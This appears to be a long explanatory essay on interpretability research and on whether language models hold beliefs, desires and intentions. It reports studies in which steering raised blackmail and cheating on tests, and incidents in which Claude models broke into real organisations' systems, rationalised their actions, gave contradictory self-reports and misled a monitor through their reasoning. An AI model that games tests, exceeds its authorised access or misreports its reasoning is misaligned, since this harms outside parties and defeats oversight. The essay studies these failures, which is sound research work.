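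Other emotions had more complicated effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Reducing "nervous", an unpleasant emotion, also increased blackmail, so a single scale from good to bad moods would not explain these results.

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but did not work for lists in general. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the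 tests passed. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. In those cases, someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of the internal state that was making cheating more likely.

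The "desperate" vector can represent the desperation of someone other than the assistant. It was derived from stories about desperate characters, and in the blackmail test it first became active when the model was reading emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text. While the model writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to representing the assistant's. The researchers found no lasting activity that recorded the assistant's own mood, although the model can recover something similar from earlier positions in the text.

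One could describe the blackmail result without attributing any emotion to the model. On this account, the model learned from human writing that desperate people do drastic things, and adding the vector makes it continue the text as if the character it is playing were desperate. This is compatible with the researchers' explanation. They define "functional emotions" as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that these may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply that the model feels anything.

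*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether Claude's emotion vectors even function like emotions. It argues that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's vectors alter its output without such a reorganisation. It also points out that human emotions do not each seem to have a fixed pattern in the brain, whereas the researchers found a consistent pattern for each emotion in Claude. This second difference may be partly due to the method, because averaging over 1,200 stories always gives one vector per emotion, even if the model represents that emotion somewhat differently from one story to the next.

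It is also uncertain how far the results extend to other models. An informal replication, *Gemotions*, used a version of the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google:

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Subtract "calm" | 91% |
| Add "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Add "calm" | 82% |

The changes were in the expected direction but small. The rate was already 86% before any steering, so it had little room to rise. Adding "calm" lowered it by only four percentage points, though it could have fallen much further.

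Steering also leaves most of the mechanism unexplained. It shows that increasing the "desperate" vector leads to more blackmail, but not which later features respond to the vector or how they produce a threat. The account of the couplet is more complete in this respect because it includes a path from the rhyme sound through the candidate words to the output.

### When nobody knows the right answer

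The behaviour in the blackmail test was visible. A model that conceals a goal is harder to study, because it may behave exactly like one with nothing to conceal. Researchers can create a case with a known answer by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking others to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports an audit of this kind. When a model does something harmful outside a planned experiment, there is no known answer, and investigators have to infer why it acted from evidence that may conflict.

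Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find a secret piece of information. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up meant that they did. Anthropic said at the time that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

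In September, after a longer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. Its new explanation is that the models read the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and that they were reckless, because they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to escape oversight.

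The strongest evidence of bias came from comparing the same model in different contexts. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. It clearly treated new information as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When the investigators showed the same pieces of information, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

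The investigators also stopped the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, this had fallen to about 15%, and for a long stretch afterwards it was close to zero. The model also admitted possible harm more often when promised that its operators would not read the answer (27%, compared with 13%).

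When the model admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was carrying on. It took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the contradictory answers cannot have been an honest report of a belief. Alternatively, the model may have had no settled belief to report. Anthropic found that rewording a question changed the answers, as we would expect if the model partly formed its beliefs as it replied.

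### Changing the evidence

In further experiments, the investigators edited the record of an incident, reran the model from that point and compared what it did, without relying on asking it anything. They did this with three models: Mythos 5, an unreleased research model that had broken into another organisation's system, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for the fictional one in its exercise.

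| Model | What the investigators added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Said they might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued with its original route |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the situation was real | Stopped within ten turns in 100% of runs, compared with 5.5% without the sentence |
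| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that it was simulated | Never stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Did so in 23% of runs, mostly only reading pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | A firmer instruction from the operator | Never did so |

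When Mythos 5 was made to doubt that the systems were simulated, it expressed much more doubt but acted just as often. If it had acted only because it believed they were simulated, it should have acted less often. It stopped following its route only when the text left no doubt that the systems were real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. "Recklessness" is a fair word for this pattern, since it means going ahead despite a recognised risk. The word describes how the model's behaviour depended on the evidence, so we can use it without knowing what was going on inside the model.

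The research model's behaviour depended much more on what it wrote about its surroundings. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was a replica. When the investigators later pointed out that it had weighed the evidence unevenly, it wrote in every answer that it had been at least somewhat biased. In a version of the exercise that let it report a fault and end the task without penalty, it did so in every run, soon after its original target had disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that breaking into other systems was a goal in itself.

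The main issue for Opus 4.7 was permission. It usually said that the company was real, and in 75% of its answers it also said that it was authorised to enter the company's systems. When the investigators asked who had given this permission, it always conceded that it had none, but it hardly ever raised the question during the exercise itself.

In these experiments, researchers identified what each model's behaviour depended on by changing the text it read, without editing its activations directly. Some of the results can also be explained without reference to motives. The investigators inserted a reminder telling Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, it stopped in 90% of runs. When three turns of its own activity came in between, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, meaning that the model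 was more likely to continue when more of the recent text was about continuing.

Training may also explain some of the bias. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume it is in one when unsure. To test whether training could reduce the bias, Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 on more exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as tasks in which the right response was to accept failure. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic did not trace the bias to a single cause.

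### Looking inside during the incidents

Anthropic also looked for differences between what the models wrote and what their activations represented. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes a model's activations in words. Another, the template lens, measures how much an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. Activations that resemble those that usually precede "perhaps", for example, may be a sign of uncertainty even when the model writes confidently.

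With the template lens, the investigators found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in the sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. They also examined 234 actions in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. We would expect this if the model had doubts that it did not express.

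Neither result is strong. The difference in the first is small, and the autoencoder can describe things that are not there. The word "real" in its descriptions is also ambiguous. A description that a real web page has loaded might mean that the page belongs to an actual company, or only that it works.

The evidence that the models were knowingly making excuses is weaker still. Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated in 2,430 answers. In 103 of them, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for instance as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the tool may simply have described the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. The investigators made a more useful comparison for the research model. They found signals of rationalising in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it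 would leave real targets alone but carried on with the task anyway, and no reliable ones in answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own. It trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But its first explanation had been wrong because it took such statements at face value. Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about half when investigators left only the actions and their results.

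The investigators therefore know a good deal about which changes would have stopped the models, but much less about the internal states that led them to continue. The investigation included no experiment like the "rabbit" one, in which researchers suppressed a particular state and saw the outcome change. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and it has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant and about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

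## Do the states found inside models count as beliefs, desires or intentions?

To settle this disagreement about belief, someone first has to say which internal states or patterns of behaviour would count as beliefs, so more experiments on the incidents could not have settled it alone. Philosophers have proposed conditions for belief, desire and intention, and researchers can now check some of these conditions inside a model.

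### From active concepts to attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we need to know a system's propositional attitudes as well as which concepts it is using. He calls the search for these attitudes propositional interpretability. Suppose that features for "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model. The model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we knew the whole proposition, we still wouldn't know the system's attitude to it. A system that represents a house being on fire could believe that the house is on fire, intend to set it on fire, or merely suppose that it is on fire in order to work out what would follow.

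Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", which means using the facts about a network's computation, and any relevant facts about its surroundings, to produce a running list of its attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement (with a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.8) that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A log for the carrot couplet would have to show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had the goal of ending the line with "rabbit" or only judged that the line would probably end that way.

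No log could list all of a system's attitudes, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, which a network would encode in its activations. A network's nearest equivalent to the beliefs a person still holds while asleep would be something stored in its weights.

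Current tools produce only fragments of such a log. Researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and it can list active features that nobody thought to look for. But the list has gaps, since only about half of London's boroughs had a feature of their own. A list of concepts also doesn't show how they combine, just as the words "dog", "man" and "bite" don't show who bit whom. Some features may not be concepts. One was active when the model flattered people, but the model may have done so without representing the concept of flattery, as a person can flatter somebody without thinking about flattery.

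Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that recovers whole propositions. One probe detects names in the activations, another detects countries, and a third identifies which name the model has linked to which country, giving results such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for relations that the researchers have prepared in advance, and the only attitude it identifies is something like belief. Researchers can train a probe for belief on statements labelled true or false, but they have no comparable labels for goals unless they have trained a model to have a known objective.

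Chalmers wants to begin this work without first deciding whether models have minds. He therefore allows "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This is a sensible start, but it weakens the conclusions. If a log showed that Claude had a goal in the thermostat's sense, we would still not know whether Claude wanted anything in the way a person does. Chalmers treats that as a separate question, and expects disputes about it to be partly verbal because people use "belief" and "desire" in several senses.

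### Four conditions for belief

We can often find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains tomorrow than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and we have no reason to think it would care about one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore recommend looking inside the model for a representation of truth, which would mark statements as true or false and help determine the output. They give four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

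**Accuracy.** For a representation to count as a belief, the answers researchers decode from it should mostly be right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a model to explain why it succeeds, and false beliefs would seldom explain that. Someone learning to interpret a stranger's language similarly assumes that the stranger is mostly right, and starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining.

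Decoded beliefs should be coherent, meaning that they are roughly consistent and stay the same when rephrased. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

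**Uniformity.** The same representation, read in the same way, should work across subjects. A direction in the activations would fail this condition if it stood for "true" in statements about geography and "false" in statements about biology.

**Use.** The representation should guide what the model does.

An experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), which Chalmers describes, shows why affecting behaviour is not enough to make a state a belief. They altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also gave related answers, such as advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when later researchers prompted an edited model to name a tower in Rome, it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", a connection that a person with that belief would make immediately.

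### What truth probes have found

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on some other negated statements. The probes had therefore not found a general representation of truth.

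Burns and colleagues (2022) instead trained probes for coherence, which does not require labelled statements. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method also failed when they rephrased statements using negation. They argue that too many properties besides truth are coherent in the required way.

Later work is more encouraging. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that in sufficiently large models, true and false statements separate along a line in the activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that probes for this pattern trained on one set of statements also worked on others, and that interventions could make a model treat a true statement as false or the reverse. They take these results as evidence for accuracy and uniformity.

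Bürger and colleagues then found two directions where others had looked for one. The first is a general direction that separates true statements from false ones. The other is sensitive to polarity, meaning that its values reverse for negated statements. In a simplified version, each direction contributes a value of 1 or −1:

| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
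| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penguins cannot fly | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Training a probe only on affirmative statements gives no basis for choosing between the two directions, because they always agree on those statements. If the probe adds the directions together, it will separate the first two statements perfectly but do no better than chance on the last two. This would explain much of the failure on negations, though not why the earlier probes still struggled when their training included some negated statements.

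Friedman and Duede worry that a model with two such directions might differ greatly from a human believer, especially if it seldom used one of them. But in the table, the polarity-sensitive value is always the truth value of the statement with "not" removed, which suggests a more ordinary interpretation. A person judging "Paris is not the capital of France" also has to consider whether Paris is the capital, and could well keep track of both answers.

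Accuracy is weaker evidence for use than for any of the other conditions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a probe that told truths from lies with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. In later layers, the information either disappeared or was no longer available to a linear probe. The overview reasonably concludes that a model may give a wrong answer even though it has already worked out the right one. But the model might equally have computed something that correlates with truth and then not used it.

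Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy. Their behaviour changed reliably when their activations were moved along the direction a probe had found, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Some of the best results came from single attention heads.

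Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts of belief, these models can have propositional attitudes. The evidence on use supports this, but as with the emotion vectors, steering shows more clearly that a state can affect behaviour than how much it normally does. To measure its normal effect, researchers would also need to apply Harding's test for use, which involves removing the information.

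### True, widely believed or merely accepted

To train and test a truth probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. Such statements, when true, also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and, in an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, believed by most Westerners. A probe might have learned to detect any of these properties instead of truth. More data of the same kind would not help, because the properties would still coincide.

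One could use popular misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, to test whether the probe tracks truth or popular belief. If it classified that claim as false, it would not be tracking what most people think. But it might still be tracking what experts think, which is hard to rule out because we rarely know of cases where experts are wrong. Claims that almost nobody has an opinion on could also help. Hardly any Westerners believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, or that it is odd. A measure of popular belief should therefore be near zero for both claims, while a believer's credence in each should be about one half.

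Models seem to keep track of what others believe. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, another small open model, as it read stories in which a character might be mistaken. Probes on some heads could tell whether a statement was true from the character's point of view, and probes on others could tell whether it was true from the point of view of an "oracle" who knew the facts. The best were more than 75% accurate, even after the researchers corrected for testing many heads. So a probe that detects a belief may have found the model's representation of a character's belief. The oracle's point of view looks closer to a belief of the model's own, but it could also be just another point of view that the story requires the model to follow.

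Another approach is to label the data by what the model will say instead of by what is true. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tests whether probes can predict, from DeepSeek-R1's activations, which answer it will eventually give to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right only 32% of the time, but a probe that could also select which positions in the text to attend to was right 88% of the time. The same kind of probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels, so the successful one was probably not working out the answers by itself. These labels avoid the confusion between truth and popular opinion, but they can't separate what the model believes from what it is going to say, which lie detection requires.

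Friedman and Duede raise a harder problem, which would remain even if a probe found exactly the statements a model treats as true. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some purpose. A barrister can accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence, even if she privately doubts it. What she accepts also guides what she does and has to be fairly consistent, so it could meet several of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake.

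During its task, Claude Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as simulated, but separate copies classified most of the same evidence as coming from real systems. This might be a case of acceptance, or of a belief confined to one context, as some philosophers think human beliefs often are. Investigators discovered the discrepancy by moving the evidence from one setting to another, and a single reading of the activations would not have revealed it. Friedman and Duede conclude that probes are too coarse to separate belief from acceptance. That is true of the studies so far, but researchers could run the same probe while varying the evidence and the stakes. Friedman and Duede describe designing the right data for this as a separate research task.

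### Desire and stable dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein use Robert Stalnaker's account of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Beliefs and desires therefore explain actions together. Somebody who opens an umbrella presumably believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry, and the belief alone would not explain the action. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they are much less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

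Some of their evidence in favour comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other player, the responder, rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents, which are language models with access to programming tools, provide richer examples. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what the agent wants to achieve and what it believes about the code.

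Goldstein and Levinstein note that a coding agent's goal comes from the user, but this seems a weak objection, since an employee can want to finish a job that somebody else assigned. They also point out that agents usually start each session without beliefs built up from earlier ones, though some products now save notes between sessions. A more serious complication they mention is that an agent's behaviour has many sources, including its original training, later tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request, so there may be no single set of goals behind it, only competing tendencies.

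The complication they take most seriously is instability. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies:

- Each session could be a separate agent. The one that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while another session's agent wants to write a good poem.
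- The model could have one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads to different behaviour in different sessions. It might then contradict itself because it is not saying what it believes.

The idea of separate agents works well when behaviour is steady within a session and varies only between sessions. It is less convincing if one irrelevant word in the first message changes what the "agent" wants, because the desire would then explain little beyond what the wording already explains. The idea of one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, is bolder, but it can easily become untestable because almost any answer might please some user. To test it, researchers would have to first predict which answers a model with that goal would avoid, and then look for an internal state that represented the user's approval and had the predicted effects.

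Internal evidence could also help with other accounts of desire. Cappelen and Dever defend the claim that language models have desires with a longer list of criteria, set out by Friedman and Duede. A system that desires something typically acts to bring it about, takes pleasure when it seems to have happened, believes that it is good, and pays attention to information about it. The system needs to meet enough of these criteria, but not all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses some activities over others consistently enough that the activities can be rated, and adding its "blissful" vector makes it choose an activity more often. This fits the criterion of acting to bring something about, and perhaps that of believing it is good. It doesn't show that the model takes pleasure in anything, so people who disagree about whether pleasure matters will disagree about whether the model meets enough of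 the criteria.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect internal evidence to be most useful to representationalists, who hold that beliefs and desires are internal states with the right causal roles. Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best explained by them, so no internal discovery could make up for erratic behaviour. Instability matters to representationalists too, because a state that guides the model under one wording but has no effect under another does not have the causal role of a desire.

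### Intention and the rhyme that lost

People have intentions as well as desires. Someone may want both to go to the cinema and to stay at home, but once she intends to go, she buys a ticket and stops weighing the two options. The philosopher Iwan Williams asked whether any states found in language models work this way. Friedman and Duede describe his assessment of two candidates.

One candidate is the function vector. If a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as "hot, cold; big, small", a model will usually continue by giving opposites. Researchers find the attention heads that contribute most to this, average each head's output over many examples of the task, and add the averages. The resulting vector can make the model perform the task. The other candidate is the output feature, which directly raises or lowers the probability of particular words. The features for a planned rhyme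 are an example.

Williams compares them with conditions drawn mainly from Bratman's work on human planning:

| Condition | What it requires | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state has the job of making the world match its content | Plausibly met in some models |
| Distance in time | It can concern something well ahead | Met for at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | There can be many ways of carrying it out | Met |
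| Commitment | It is fairly stable, fits with other intentions and ends deliberation | Doubtful |
| Planning | It belongs to a wider system of plans | Doubtful |

The directive function matters most for telling an aim from a forecast. On a theory like Millikan's, whether a pattern is an aim or a forecast depends on its history. If training kept the "rabbit" pattern because it helped predict what people had written, its function seems to be forecasting. If later training rewarded the model for good rhymes, the pattern may have acquired the function of producing them. To find out which happened, we would need to look beyond the pattern itself, perhaps by comparing the model before and after the later training.

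Williams's main objection is that these states lack the commitment of a human intention. In his example, a model that has settled on "hat" as the last word of a couplet often writes a line that "cat" could also complete, so the rhyme it did not choose still influences the line. Somebody who has formed an intention is supposed to have stopped deliberating. Williams therefore concludes that if these states are intentions, they are not intentions in the human sense.

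Friedman and Duede answer that people often keep a Plan B. A traveller who intends to catch the 9:15 train may choose a route to the station that also passes the bus stop, so the bus affects her route even though she fully intends to take the train. A line that leaves room for "cat" could be a similar sensible precaution.

The reply shows that influence from an unchosen option is compatible with intention, but not that the model had a Plan B, because two words merely competing to end a line would also both influence it. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude 3.5 Haiku used "habit", which we would expect on either view. The traveller's case is more than a competition because she gives the train priority and doesn't reconsider every time she thinks of the bus. Researchers could test for the same priority in the model by slightly strengthening the unchosen rhyme halfway through the line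 and seeing whether the model kept its first choice until something made that choice hard to carry out. If small changes could switch the ending at any point, Williams's doubt would be justified.

### Does the evidence have to be internal?

According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever think findings from mechanistic interpretability are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains how a brain behaves without being directly involved in its neural circuits. Someone who studied only the firing of neurons would never discover the module, even though it would be indispensable for explaining what the brain does. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever base their own case for beliefs and desires in language models directly on the fact that the models answer questions and make suggestions.

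A language model seems to have no equivalent of the Chomsky module. Its weights and input determine the probability of every output, so anything that constrains those outputs must be present somewhere in the computation. An attribution graph might miss a constraint that is spread very widely, but that would be a limitation of the graph. The example therefore supports caution about particular tools more than it supports the claim that internal evidence could never be enough.

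The claim that such evidence isn't necessary is stronger, and Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree with it. People successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without looking inside anyone's head. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, replies that we can't simply extend this practice to language models. When a child passes a test that adults pass by thinking, we assume the child is thinking too, because we know that children's brains resemble adults' and have the same evolutionary origin. We have much less reason to assume this about a silicon system trained on much of the internet.

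Grzankowski gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was really responding to slight, unintended movements by the people around him. The example supports his point that the right answers can come from the wrong process. But the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered what Hans was doing without examining his brain. Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, and Hans began to fail. Well-chosen behavioural tests can reveal a good deal about how a system gets its answers, though with a language model it is hard to be sure that the training text contained nothing similar to the test.

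Beckmann and Queloz prefer to grade a model's understanding rather than give a single verdict. At the lowest grade, a model connects different appearances of the same thing, as when one feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, descriptions of it in several languages and pictures of it. At the next grade, it connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. At the highest grade, it finds a principle that unifies many facts, as the network that learned modular addition did.

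The middle grade is the closest to belief, but the comparison can be awkward, as it is when Claude recalls Jordan's sport. The words "plays" and "sport" activate a path that favours sports in general, including football. Jordan's name activates another path, which favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Neither path alone looks like the belief that Jordan plays basketball. We could say that the two together make up the belief, and Chalmers allows for this, since he thinks a system can have propositional attitudes without being built out of them. But an engineer who wanted to change the belief would have to find every path that contributed to it. Missing one might leave the model in the same position as GPT-J with the Eiffel Tower.

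Parallel paths can also conflict. In work that Beckmann and Queloz cite, researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly processed the logical form of an argument. Other mechanisms, which responded to the plausibility of the statements, sometimes overrode it, so the models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. People make the same kind of mistake. This is evidence against perfect coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein do not require, but it is hardly evidence that the models lack beliefs.

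Beckmann and Queloz conclude that researchers should study how models understand instead of asking whether they do. This approach suits a science of unfamiliar minds, and the conditions for belief also support it because they can be met to different degrees. It would not be enough for a lie detector, which has to determine whether a model is lying.

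## How much do current methods leave unexplained?

Researchers who look for a plan or a belief inside a model mostly work with features, which capture only part of what the model computes. A search that finds no signs of deception means little unless we know how much it could have missed. Published estimates of the part that features miss range from about a tenth to about three quarters, mainly because researchers have measured different things.

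### One error, several percentages

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines what a sparse autoencoder leaves out as the original activation minus the autoencoder's reconstruction. In the toy layer with three neurons, the activation was (3, 1, 1) and this remainder was (1, −1/3, −1/3).

Researchers usually measure the size of the remainder by comparing sums of squares. The squares of the remainder's entries add up to 11/9 and those of the activation's entries add up to 11, so the features leave one ninth, or 11%, unexplained. In practice, researchers add up the squares over many activations, measuring each activation from the average (taken to be zero here), and call the resulting ratio the fraction of variance unexplained.

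Attribution graphs measure how much the remainder contributes to later features. The toy feature "say rabbit" received 7, of which the remainder contributed 5/3, or 24%. A second feature that adds neuron 1, twice neuron 2, and neuron 3 receives 6, and the remainder contributes 1 − 2/3 − 1/3 = 0. The remainder is 11% of the activation, but it contributes 24% of what the first feature receives and none of what the second receives.

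Researchers can also count the prompts for which a graph gives them a satisfying explanation. A graph may show the step they wanted to understand despite large errors, or miss it despite small ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the literature calls all three quantities "dark matter", although they are not interchangeable.

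### Larger dictionaries

According to Shi and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic used dictionaries of three sizes in 2024 to explain activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Engels and colleagues studied how the unexplained part changes with the size of the dictionary. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and compared autoencoders that had about 60 features active at a time. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text because autoencoders rebuild early tokens more easily. Shi and colleagues give the curve that fits the results, where *U* is the fraction of variance unexplained and *d* is the number of features in the dictionary:

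*U* = 0.186 + 2.708 × *d*^(−0.317)

For a dictionary of 16,384 features, *d*^0.317 is about 21.7. Dividing 2.708 by this gives 0.125, and adding 0.186 gives 0.31. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Features in the dictionary | Part that shrinks | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| About 16 million | 0.014 | 0.20 |
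| No limit | 0 | 0.186 |

Making the dictionary 64 times larger, from 16,384 features to 1,048,576, removes less than a third of the unexplained variance. Each doubling removes about a fifth of the unexplained variance above a floor of 0.186. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the dictionaries the researchers measured, so nobody has observed this floor, and we can't tell from the curve alone why there would be one.

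A year later, Ameisen and colleagues reported an error of about 11.5% for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features. We can't place these figures on the Gemma curve, because a transcoder predicts the outputs of the MLPs, while the Gemma autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream.

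An autoencoder can have a low error without finding the right features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, who made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known patterns in a space of 100 dimensions, then trained autoencoders with 3,200 features on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the patterns, while another design found 99.9% of them. The patterns were random and unrelated to one another, which we would not expect in a language model. Still, the study shows that the percentage of variance an autoencoder explains doesn't measure how much of the underlying structure it has found.

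### Tracing influence back to the prompt

The replacement score measures how much of an output an attribution graph can trace back to the prompt. To calculate it, we start at the output and work backwards, dividing the influence on each node among its inputs in proportion to their size. Some of the influence reaches the words of the prompt, and the rest stops at error nodes, which have no inputs. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that 61% of the influence reached the prompt when they used a cross-layer transcoder. When they used ordinary transcoders, one for each layer and with the same total number of features, 37% did.

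They also calculated completeness, a more lenient score that gives partial credit. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than error nodes. The two kinds of transcoder scored almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

The cross-layer transcoder scored higher mainly because its paths were shorter, and much less because it made smaller errors at each step. Its paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary transcoders. Losses compound with each step backwards, so if 80% of the influence survives each one, two steps leave 64% and three leave 51%. As a rough check, survival rates of 80% per step for the cross-layer transcoder and 78% for the ordinary ones give 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37.

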